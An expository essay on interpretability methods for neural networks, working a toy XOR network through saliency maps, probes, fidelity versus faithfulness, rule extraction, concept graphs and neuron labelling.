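# Explaining Neural Network Decisions by Hidden Features and the Relations Between Them

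## What it means to explain a decision by features and their relations

A neural network is a program that uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers need not understand the resulting mechanism, and in almost all cases they don't.

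One could always explain a network's output by listing every operation behind it. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, call such an explanation perfectly complete but show why it is impractical. ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise argues that the full chain of functions would be of no use to a human reader.

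An explanation that a person can follow has to leave out most of the network's arithmetic. One family of methods first picks out features, which are properties of the input that the explanation treats as single units ("there is fur in the picture", "the sentence is in French"), and then describes how those features combine to produce the output. It is hard to know whether the features and combinations in the explanation are the ones that actually produced the output.

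### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training fixes the weights and biases, while the activations change with every input.

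A classifier's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible label, and a language model's produces one for each possible next piece of text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of "dog" can therefore fall either because its own logit fell or because the logit for "wolf" rose.

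Network A, a toy with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, has two hidden units and one output score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | contribution of h1 to y | contribution of h2 to y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. This function is called XOR, or "exclusive or". *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (Ma, 2025) explains that no linear model can compute it, because no straight line separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. Network A computes it using its hidden layer. On the input (1,1), h1 has activation 2 and contributes +2, while h2 has activation 1 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −2 and the total is 0. The feature "any input on" (h1) raises the score, and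 "both on" (h2) cancels that increase. The input (0,0) also gives 0, but only because neither feature is active.

### What a saliency map gives and what it omits

The most familiar explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, which attach a number to each part of the input according to how much it mattered. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, built one by removing pieces of the picture. Their method takes a small square patch, typically 10 pixels wide, swaps in ten plausible fillings drawn to suit the surrounding pixels, and averages the probability that the network then gives to a label c. The patch's score is its weight of evidence:

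WE = log2 odds(c | whole image) − log2 odds(c | image without the patch)

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). A positive score means that the patch supported the label, a negative one that it counted against it. The patch slides across the image, and each pixel receives the average score of all the patches that covered it.

When a network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "cockatoo", a map of the evidence for that label showed the bird's face as evidence for it and parts of the body as evidence against. Zintgraf and colleagues suggested that the network most likely took those parts as evidence for its second choice, white wolf. That may well be right, but it is a conjecture about how parts and labels relate, and the map does not show that relation. Their elephant pictures show a similar gap. The three top labels were all kinds of elephant, and maps made from the logits looked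 much alike for all three. Maps made from the probabilities, where the labels compete, differed and showed that the ears determined which label won.

Network A gives an exact example of this omission. Suppose each input is scored by taking y and subtracting the average of y over both possible values of that input. On (1,1), each input scores 0 − ½(0 + 1) = −½, and on (0,0) each also scores −½. The two cases have the same output and the same map, although two active hidden units cancel on (1,1) and neither is active on (0,0). Scoring against a replacement value of 0 does distinguish the cases (the maps become −1, −1 and 0, 0), but it does not reveal the cancellation either. The plain sum 2 − x1 − x2 has the same output and the same map on (1,1), and it involves no cancellation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accordingly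 treat saliency as a measure of local sensitivity, valid at one input and dependent on the analyst's choice of what replaces the missing part.

### Extraction, then relations

A saliency map lacks the second step. *UFO* (2023), a method for explaining image classifiers, expresses the two-step scheme as h_pred ∘ h_conc, where h_conc turns what the network has computed so far into a list of concepts and h_pred turns that list into a prediction. Some researchers start with a concept and look for the place in the network that corresponds to it. Others first break the network into parts and then ask what each part does, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering.

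Explaining a decision by features and their relations requires choosing which units to treat as features. Input regions, such as image patches or words, are the easiest to identify, but using them doesn't show how the network processes the input. Inside the network, neurons are the obvious choice. Network dissection, a method Gilpin and colleagues describe, scores each neuron by how well its activity picks out labelled objects, parts, textures and colours in pictures. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

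One remedy is to look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which this is enough. Two features each sit on their own neuron. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost, and the features still lie along two perpendicular directions. Another remedy is the concept cluster, a group of image patches or activations that lie close together and that a person names. Both remedies run into trouble if the superposition hypothesis is right and the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, because there are then too few perpendicular directions for each feature to have its own. Sparse features are meant to address this problem. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, learns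 a large set of them and rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few.

Relations also come in several types, and network A has an instance of each. Co-activation means that features tend to be active together. In network A, h2 is never active without h1. A logical rule links features to an outcome, as in "if h1 is active and h2 is not, then y is 1". An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. Starting from (0,0), switching on either x1 or x2 alone raises y by 1, but switching on both leaves y unchanged, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. A causal effect is what happens when an experimenter changes a feature. Forcing h2 to 0 on the input (1,1) raises y from 0 to 2. An attribution edge measures how much one feature directly contributes to another on a single input. Here it is activation times weight, so the edge from h2 to y is −2 on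 (1,1) and 0 on (1,0).

These relations are not interchangeable. The units h1 and h2 are active together but push the output in opposite directions, which co-activation alone does not show. The relation we find also depends on the units we choose. The inputs of network A interact strongly, but the output only adds the contributions of its hidden units. The same −2 appears in both descriptions because h1 is a plain sum of x1 and x2 on these inputs, so only h2 can make the joint effect of the inputs differ from the sum of their separate effects.

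### Four claims of rising strength

If we explain network A's output on (1,1) by saying that "both on" cancels "any on", we are making four claims: the feature "both on" is present in the hidden layer, the network uses it, the features combine in the stated way, and the same explanation holds for other inputs. Each claim after the first needs additional evidence.

The usual evidence that a feature is present is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. The probe counts as evidence only if it beats a predictor that never sees the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that the implications of a good score are less obvious than people assume, and that people often read a bad score as proof that the feature is absent. In Network A, that reading of a bad score would be wrong. Over the four inputs, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and its correlation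 with "the inputs differ" is exactly zero, so a linear probe on h1 does not detect the feature, but the rule "h1 equals 1" recovers it perfectly. Shi and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which two rarely active features are packed into a single number. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, while the share recovered by a readout with a ReLU approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

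Showing that a feature is present in a network does not show that the network uses it. If we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), to network A and give it an output weight of 0, a probe on h3 detects "x1 is on" without error, but h3 has no effect on y. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, such as ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this difference with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, we can say that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that we have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network might also produce refusals.

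*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter requirement, adapted from Harding (2023). Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and one can make the network misrepresent the property by copying in activations from another input, so that it treats the present input as having the property. This copying is called activation patching. Suppose we run network A on (1,0) but give h2 the value 1 that it has on (1,1). The output moves in the expected direction but overshoots, falling from 1 to −1, whereas the network returns 0 on (1,1). It overshoots because no input gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 together. Interventions are the best evidence that a network uses information, but they often measure how it responds to a state it would never enter by itself.

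Testing the claim about how the features combine requires more interventions. Ablating h2 on (1,1) raises y to 2, which fits the account in which h2 subtracts. It also fits an account in which h2 acts as a gate, so that y equals h1 when h2 is inactive and 0 when it is active. The two accounts agree on all four inputs and on the effect of ablating h2. But if h1 is ablated on (1,1), subtraction predicts −2 and the gate predicts 0. Network A gives −2, which supports subtraction. Shi and colleagues require this kind of evidence, a correct prediction about an experiment that wasn't used to form the account, for what they call mechanistic faithfulness, the top level of their own six-level scale of claims.

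Now let x1 = 2 and x2 = 0. Then h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0, as on (1,1), although only one input is on. The label "both on" was wrong, or at least too narrow, because h2 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. Tests using only zeros and ones could not have revealed this. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a label describes a feature relative to the examples used to choose the label. If honesty and formality always occur together in the examples, more examples of that kind can't show which of the two a feature represents.

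In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of neural networks, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half were worded so that they could be read as claiming more than the method supported. I would not rely on the exact share, because a language model did the main annotation, the sample was not a formal one, and verbs such as "encodes" have both a modest and an ambitious sense.

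### Fidelity and faithfulness

Many methods explain a network by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. The surrogate's fidelity is the fraction of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds both words used for how well an explanation captures the model's true behaviour, whereas *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) links fidelity to the model's predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish most sharply between "behavioural faithfulness", where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, and "explanatory faithfulness", where the intermediate steps match as well.

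A surrogate for network A shows how far apart the two can lie:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The surrogate's features are "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on". It agrees with network A on all four inputs, so its fidelity is 100%, but it gives a false account of how network A reaches its answer. On (1,1), both of the surrogate's units are at 0, while network A's are at 2 and 1 and their contributions to the output cancel. Conversely, a surrogate can describe the steps almost correctly and have lower fidelity. One that keeps h1 and h2 but changes the output weight from −2 to −1.9 gives 0.1 instead of 0 on (1,1), so its fidelity is 75% if outputs must match exactly.

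Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. At (½, ½), network A outputs 1, but the surrogate with perfect fidelity on the counted inputs outputs 0. *UFO* therefore distinguishes three levels of agreement: matching only the predicted label, matching all the scores on a chosen set of images, and matching all the scores on every possible image. Even the strictest level compares only outputs, and two different procedures can produce the same outputs for every input.

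An explanation with high fidelity can therefore still be incomplete. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) notes that an explanation may lead to the correct decision while omitting features that the model relied on, which would be a serious omission if the model used an applicant's gender in a hiring decision. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes a related criticism of tests of the explanations that language models write in words. Those tests examine only the model's outputs, not its inner workings, so they establish only whether the model is consistent with itself.

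Faithfulness is harder to measure because it needs something to compare the explanation with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network which generalises contains a unique, idealised explanation in terms of its own learned structures. Joshi and colleagues argue more cautiously that evidence normally narrows the candidates to a class whose members available tests cannot distinguish. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence rules out all its rivals. The two positions are compatible, since a unique explanation may exist even if the experiments run so far cannot identify it. The formula for network A is enough to settle every question about it. Researchers also have the complete formula for a large trained network, including every weight, but it does not show which features the network uses.

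### From extracted rules to attribution graphs

The two-step idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers turned small, shallow networks into if-then rules and decision trees, some by analysing the network unit by unit and others by treating it as a black box, as Gilpin and colleagues recount. Saliency maps for deep image classifiers arrived in 2013 and 2014. LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate to the network's behaviour around one input, followed in 2016. By 2018, network dissection was matching single neurons to visual concepts, and concept activation vectors were matching directions in activation space to concepts. Work on circuits, the subsets of units and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour, developed in image models around 2020. The best-known account of the superposition hypothesis appeared in 2022. Sparse autoencoders for language models followed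 in 2023, and transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations, in 2024. Attribution graphs joined the two steps for language models in 2025. In a graph for a single prompt, the nodes are the active sparse features, and each edge represents one feature's direct effect on another.

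## Rules and concept graphs fitted to hidden layers

Researchers have long tried to make networks readable by fitting if-then rules to them and scoring the rules by their fidelity to the network. They call a method pedagogical if it treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its inputs and outputs alone, and decompositional if it learns rules for the units or layers inside. Both kinds of rules can have high fidelity, but pedagogical rules don't describe hidden features.

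### Extracting rules layer by layer

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction, and one can read each path through it as a rule. Network A, the small XOR network with hidden units h1 ("any input on") and h2 ("both on"), shows how a decompositional method proceeds. The first tree predicts the output from the hidden activations. Two tests are enough, and the path that ends in y = 1 gives the rule

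IF h1 > 0.5 AND h2 ≤ 0.5 THEN y = 1

or "h1 on and h2 off". Each test in this rule then needs its own tree, which predicts it from the inputs. The test h1 > 0.5 comes out true if x1 is on, or if x1 is off and x2 is on. The test h2 ≤ 0.5 comes out true if x1 is off, or if x1 is on and x2 is off. Substituting these conditions into the first rule yields four combinations. Two of them require x1 to be both on and off, and deleting them leaves

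IF x1 is on AND x2 is off THEN y = 1

IF x1 is off AND x2 is on THEN y = 1

Like the first tree, the rule "h1 is between 0.5 and 1.5" picks out exactly the inputs with y = 1, and both have 100% fidelity. The scores that tree learners use give no reason to prefer either one, but this rule leaves out h2, which the network needs to get (1,1) right.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended this procedure to networks with several hidden layers, which most earlier decompositional methods could not handle. For each output class, the algorithm fits a tree that predicts the class from the activations of the last hidden layer. Every threshold test in that tree becomes a yes-or-no target for new trees, which predict it from the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. If a test appears in several rules, the algorithm fits trees for it only once. It then merges the rules from the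 output down, replacing each test with the rules that describe it one layer below and deleting impossible rules and redundant conditions. Before any trees are fitted, an optional pruning step drops the least important inputs one by one, as long as the network's accuracy does not fall by more than a set amount (5% or 10% in the experiments).

The five test networks were small. One distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, one recognised letters, and two learned artificial rules over five attributes. Zilke and colleagues built the fifth by hand to compute XOR over eight inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. The competing pedagogical method applied the same tree learner to only the network's inputs and outputs. Of 141 DeepRED runs with various settings, about 46% ran out of memory or exceeded 24 hours. For the digit network, which had 784 inputs, only 4 of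 21 runs finished, all with pruning.

Access to the hidden layers did not always help. In the first artificial task, the class depended partly on whether one attribute was larger than another, which threshold tests express badly. DeepRED's best rules for this task had higher fidelity than the pedagogical ones and were much shorter. In the second artificial task, which suits decision trees, the pedagogical rules had higher fidelity and were shorter. Zilke and colleagues could only suggest that the network's inner structure somehow hindered their algorithm. Giving DeepRED more training examples also often lowered its fidelity on this network and on the letter network.

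DeepRED's clearest success was on eight-input XOR. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, while the pedagogical method never did better than chance on inputs it had not seen. DeepRED did better because it used the hidden layers. The network combines its inputs in stages, so the examples only need to cover the combinations that matter at each stage. For a four-input version, Zilke and colleagues note that four of the 16 possible examples, 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110, are enough because they contain every combination of the first two inputs and of the last two. I take the eight-input result as evidence that the intermediate rules captured part of the mechanism, since the pedagogical method, which had no access to the hidden layers, failed on the same examples.

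However, the final rule set has 128 rules with 8 conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in all. It is just a list of every input for which the output is 1. Only the intermediate rules show the stages that made the extraction possible, and merging removes those rules.

### Two networks with the same rules

Network B is the surrogate that earlier gave a false account of network A, now treated as a network in its own right. Its hidden features are "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on":

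g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

| x1 | x2 | h1 (A) | h2 (A) | g1 (B) | g2 (B) | y (both networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer-by-layer extraction from network B gives the hidden rule "g1 on or g2 on". Once we substitute the inputs, we get the same two final rules as for network A. These rules have 100% fidelity to both networks, so we could not tell which network the rules came from by further testing on these four inputs.

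The hidden rules differ, but a fidelity score computed at the output does not check them. Scoring each hidden rule against the activations it describes would at least expose a rule about g1 wrongly attached to network A. It would not show whether h2 matters, because the rule "h1 is between 0.5 and 1.5" also gets a perfect score. An intervention does show this, since ablating h2 on (1,1) changes network A's output. In network B, both hidden units are already 0 on that input, so ablating either one changes nothing.

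### Convolution kernels as true-or-false conditions

Networks for photographs have far too many neurons to give each one its own condition. Many of them are convolutional, meaning they apply small filters, called kernels, at every position in the image, and each kernel produces a grid of activations. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) turns each grid into a single true-or-false condition, or atom. It adds up the absolute values in the grid and counts the kernel as active if the total exceeds that kernel's average over the training images. A tree learner then predicts the class from these atoms and their negations. Adding up the grid discards position, so a rule can depend on whether there is a crowd in the picture but not on where the crowd is.

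The choice of threshold can limit how closely the rules match the network. In network A, h1 averages 1 over the four inputs and h2 averages ¼, so under ERIC's definition both units are active only on (1,1). The atoms do not distinguish (0,0) from (0,1) and (1,0), so no rule built from them can match the network on more than three of the four inputs. A threshold of 0.5 on each unit would allow a perfect match.

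Townsend and colleagues trained ten networks on road scenes using VGG16, a standard image classifier, one for each combination of three classes from desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. They extracted 25 to 36 rules from the last convolutional layer of each network, using 33 to 56 distinct conditions from the layer's 512 kernels. The networks classified between 81.5% and 94.7% of test images correctly, and the rules between 69.6% and 90.3%. The gap between a network and its rules ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points.

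A small gap in accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, because two classifiers can make equally many mistakes on different images. On desert road, forest road and highway, the network scored 81.5% and the rules 81.4%, so they could disagree on as many as 37% of the images. On desert road, forest road and street, which had the most accurate rule set, the network scored 94.7% and the rules 90.3%. Fidelity there must lie between 85% and 95.6%, which is quite good for 25 rules. When Townsend and colleagues included more layers, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

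Townsend and colleagues named each kernel by looking at the ten training images that activated it most. One of the resulting rules is "crowd and no grass, therefore street", which would be a poor rule in general but is reasonable for a network that has seen only deserts, forests and streets. Another rule, "grass and no trees, therefore desert", misclassified a photograph of a forest road with few visible trees, and the network made the same mistake. Shared mistakes like this are better evidence that the rules reflect the network than shared correct answers, since two unrelated classifiers will both get an easy picture right. But the paper shows only three example images, too few to establish how common such mistakes are. The kernel names are also less reliable than the rules. One kernel was labelled "TreesMisc" although it responded to pictures with something in the centre, such as cars,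 a lake or planks of wood.

### Whether hidden units have simple rules at all

DeepRED and ERIC both lengthen their rules to make them more accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this trade-off for each layer separately. They used M-of-N rules, which are true when at least M of N listed conditions hold. In network A, for instance, "h1 on" is 1-of-{x1 on, x2 on}, "h2 on" is 2-of-{x1 on, x2 on}, and "output on" is 2-of-{h1 on, h2 off}. The format suits neural networks because a unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold behaves much like an M-of-N rule with equal weights.

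The error E(R) of a rule R is the fraction of test inputs on which the rule and the hidden unit disagree. To measure complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez write the rule out as a list of every combination of M conditions that would make it true. The list has M × C(N, M) conditions, where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M things out of N. A 5-of-13 rule stands for 6,435 conditions and a 3-of-4 rule for 12. They take the logarithm and divide it by the logarithm for the most complex rule possible, which gives a complexity C(R) between 0 and 1. The search looks for the rule with the lowest value of

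L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R)

where a larger β penalises complexity more heavily. Trying every set of conditions would take too long, so the search ranks a unit's inputs by the size of their weights and considers only the top N for each N. For one unit in the first layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing, raising β changed the best rule from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 and then to a single condition, whose error was about five times that of the first rule.

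The main experiment used three networks trained on handwritten digits. Each rule received the network's true activations from the layer before, so errors could not build up. Even so, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for the internal layers that was both simple and accurate, and in the worst layers some error remained however complex the rule. They suspect that many inputs individually have too little effect to include in a rule but together have a large one. The final layer was much easier to describe with rules in two of the three networks. In the standard digit network, rules with a complexity of 0.06 agreed with the output units 98.7% of the time. In the third network, which had learned its hidden features without labels, they found no accurate rule even for the final layer at any complexity they tried.

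If the output unit for a given digit is on for about one image in ten, a rule that is always false agrees with it on about 90% of images. The final-layer figure of 98.7% is a real improvement on that baseline, but a smaller one than it first appears. Agreement also depends on the test inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them all. Rules replacing the network's output layer classified 376 of them correctly. The researchers present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 376 of the images, although they had agreed almost perfectly on ordinary ones.

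Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave open whether the failure in the internal layers is a fact about networks or a weakness of the search. On small networks, a more exhaustive rule search called CORELS beat the M-of-N search by about three percentage points or less at similar complexity, which suggests that the M-of-N search was not failing there mainly because of its shortcut. CORELS was too slow for the larger networks. The result also concerns rules whose conditions are thresholds on single neurons, and much of the later work builds its explanations from other units.

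### Concept graphs

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, derive concepts from groups of image patches that produce similar activations in the network. For each class, they search only the image regions that a saliency map marks as relevant, select the most important groups, and average the network's activations over each group. A fire engine's concepts might be its grill, bumper, wheels and ladder. The method then cuts a new image into patches and treats a concept as present if some patch has activations close to that concept's average.

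The concepts become the nodes of a structural concept graph. An edge runs in each direction between every pair of nodes and carries two things, the positions of the two patches in the picture and a learned number e_ji for how strongly concept j influences concept i. The same picture gets a separate graph for every candidate class, so that one can ask both why the network chose "fire engine" and why it did not choose "ambulance". A second network, which works on graphs, repeatedly updates the description f_i of each concept from those of its neighbours. Leaving out the positions, the update is

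new f_i = W1·f_i + Σ_j e_ji·W2·f_j

where W1 and W2 are learned weights. Ge and colleagues train this graph network to reproduce the original network's scores, including on pictures with one concept masked out. They then calculate how much each node and edge contributed to the score for each class.

The nodes come from the original network's activations, but the edges come from the surrogate. The graph network learned the numbers e_ji because they helped it imitate the scores, and the original network may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The same problem arose with networks A and B, and the surrogate here is much more flexible.

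Ge and colleagues also tested their explanations on the original network. They took 119 pictures that Xception, an image classifier, had misclassified, and replaced the concepts that counted against the correct class with better examples from other pictures of that class. Only 5 pictures remained misclassified, compared with 117 when they pasted in random patches and 115 when they swapped concepts that were already good for other good ones. This is strong evidence that the method finds the patches responsible for a mistake, but weaker evidence about relations, because the method attributed 108 of the 119 errors to concepts and structure together and only 6 to structure alone. In another test, they moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, and the contributions of the edges connected to the wheels fell. This shows the surrogate is sensitive to position, which its edges contain by design.

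Ge and colleagues also tested relations more directly, by training a classifier on toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, with each class always photographed in a single pose. On test pictures with mixed poses, the classifier was right 50% of the time. According to the graphs, most of its errors came from the structure relating the concepts, not from the concepts themselves. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in varied poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the old pose had no effect. The diagnosis was correct, but Ge and colleagues had created the bias themselves and knew what to look for.

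These graphs connect concepts within one picture. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) instead describes the concepts a network has learned for a class at each layer and how they connect to the next layer's concepts.

### Concepts and relations supplied by people

A different approach is to write down the relations first and then look for the features. An ontology is a list of concepts with logical statements about how they relate. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) wrote one for simple drawings of trains. In their ontology, a train is type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train, and any train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train. They trained three networks to recognise types A, B and C without giving them the ontology, and each reached about 99% accuracy.

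For each concept they then trained a probe, which they call a mapping network, on the main network's activations. With 800 labelled examples, the probes for the four best-detected relevant concepts in each network reached accuracies between 93.7% and 99.5%. Concepts irrelevant to a network's task were generally harder to detect, and the probes could not reliably detect open-roofed cars, which were irrelevant to all three types, in any network. Some probes needed very few activations; the one for "empty train" reached 99.4% using 2 of 10,480. To check what the probes responded to, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered parts of each drawing with a grey square. They judged by eye that the resulting changes in the probe's output made sense in 94% of the images.

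When the probes detect "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train", a logic program can derive type B and list the statements it needed. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call this list a justification. They count a justification as correct if the probes detected its concepts correctly. All the justifications were correct for between 85.5% and 94.2% of test images, depending on the network. They did not test whether the network combined the concepts in the stated way, and they warn that their justifications are plausible accounts, not necessarily how the network reached its output. They compare giving a justification to describing a shape in Cartesian or polar coordinates after having understood it without either.

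Probes can still rule out some explanations. In network A the hidden activations are the same on (1,0) and (0,1), so no classifier could detect "only x1 is on" from them. In network B they are the same on (0,0) and (1,1), so "both on" is undetectable there. An ontology that defined XOR through "only x1 is on" would fit network B but not network A's hidden layer. A failed probe would reveal this mismatch, which output fidelity could not. A successful probe is weaker evidence than a failed one. For example, probes could detect long trains well in the network for type C trains simply because most of that network's type C examples were long.

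### Recent rules for neurons and attention

In *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025) look for pairs of rules that pick out the same cases using two different sets of variables. One rule may concern neurons and the other medical tests, or the two may concern layers of different networks. They measure agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of cases that satisfy both rules divided by the number that satisfy at least one. In a network that predicts dementia levels, neuron 9 had an activation between 0 and 0.485 for nearly the same patients who scored between 1 and 10 on a clinical dementia scale. This pair of rules described 125 patients and had a Jaccard index of 0.828.

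The method is flexible, and short rules about individual neurons are easy to read. But some matches rest on few cases. Another pair links intervals for three neurons with intervals for five medical measurements. It has an index of 0.75, because 12 patients satisfy both rules and 16 satisfy at least one. The eight intervals use 16 numerical limits to describe those 16 patients. Mihelčić and colleagues report a probability of less than one in a trillion that two unrelated rules would overlap so much, but their calculation treats the pair as a random draw, although an algorithm had searched for pairs that match. Even a perfect match would not show that these neurons affect the prediction.

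A more direct reply to Odense and d'Avila Garcez comes from work on language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. A head does this by taking a weighted average over positions in the text, with weights that add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues described the input and output of each head in GPT-2 small, a small, early language model, using sparse features instead of neurons. They then derived candidate rules from the head's learned weights, using two scores. The attention score measures how strongly a feature q of the current word draws attention to a feature k of an earlier word. The value score measures how much k then raises or lowers a given output feature.

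If both scores are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, such as "a Canadian city, and later the word *speaks*, promotes *English*". An absence rule arises when another feature draws more attention than k but has a negative value score. Because the attention weights add up to 1, this distractor takes attention away from k, and it also lowers the output feature. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, including one in which a feature became more active the more often "games" had appeared.

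They tested the skip-gram rules by predicting whether an output feature was active, and about 100 rules per feature described most features well. This partly answers the earlier pessimism, since rules do fit inside a network once the units are sparse features. But 100 rules is not a simple description of one feature when ERIC needed about 30 for a whole classifier. The fit was also worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that did not activate it, and left out weak activations.

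Friedman and colleagues also tested absence rules by changing the input. In the first layer, they took texts that activated a feature and added one to four copies of a distracting word at the beginning. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy. It is less clear how common such rules are, because the paper gives the share of features with a distractor as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places. One feature appeared to detect the ends of web addresses, with "://" followed later by "com", but an earlier "twitter" suppressed it. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature most would have no reason to suspect the exception.

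## What activates neurons, and which neurons activate together

Extracted rules often depend on names that someone gave to hidden units by looking at the inputs that activate them. This evidence is observational, because the researcher records the network's activations on many inputs without changing the network. The records show what a neuron responds to in the chosen data and which neurons respond together, but not how the network uses those responses. Researchers have also disagreed for several years about whether most neurons respond to any one thing.

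### Naming a neuron

The simplest way to name a neuron is to sort a large set of inputs by how strongly they activate it, look at the top ten or twenty, and write down what they have in common. In convolutional networks, "neuron" usually means a whole kernel, and the inputs are sorted by the largest or average value in the kernel's output grid.

The resulting name depends on which inputs were available. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this dependence on the dataset among the reasons researchers turned away from single neurons. The strongest examples are also a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate the neuron, so researchers can miss a second role it has at moderate activations.

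A second method builds an input instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. Extra terms usually penalise unnatural pixel patterns, because otherwise the picture tends to turn into high-frequency noise. Since the picture is built from the neuron's responses rather than chosen from existing photographs, it can show whether the neuron responds to a dog's head or to the grass around it.

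However, it shows only one peak. In network A, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) rises equally with both inputs wherever it is active. If each input can range from 0 to 2, a search that starts at (0.6, 0.6) raises both together until it reaches (2, 2). This result supports the label "both on", which is wrong because (2, 0) activates h2 just as strongly as (1, 1).

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the human judge with a score. It needs pictures in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a concept such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped". For neuron k, the method sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the picture, and marks the pixels above the threshold. If M_k is the set of marked pixels over all the pictures and L_c is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the score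 is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|

Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 5,000 pixels, people have labelled 20,000 pixels as "dog", and 4,000 pixels are in both sets. The union has 5,000 + 20,000 − 4,000 = 21,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000/21,000, or 0.19, even though 80% of the neuron's strong activations are on dogs. If all 5,000 were on dogs, the score would still be only 0.25, because few pixels pass the threshold for strong activation. This helps to explain why Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector when its best score exceeded 0.04.

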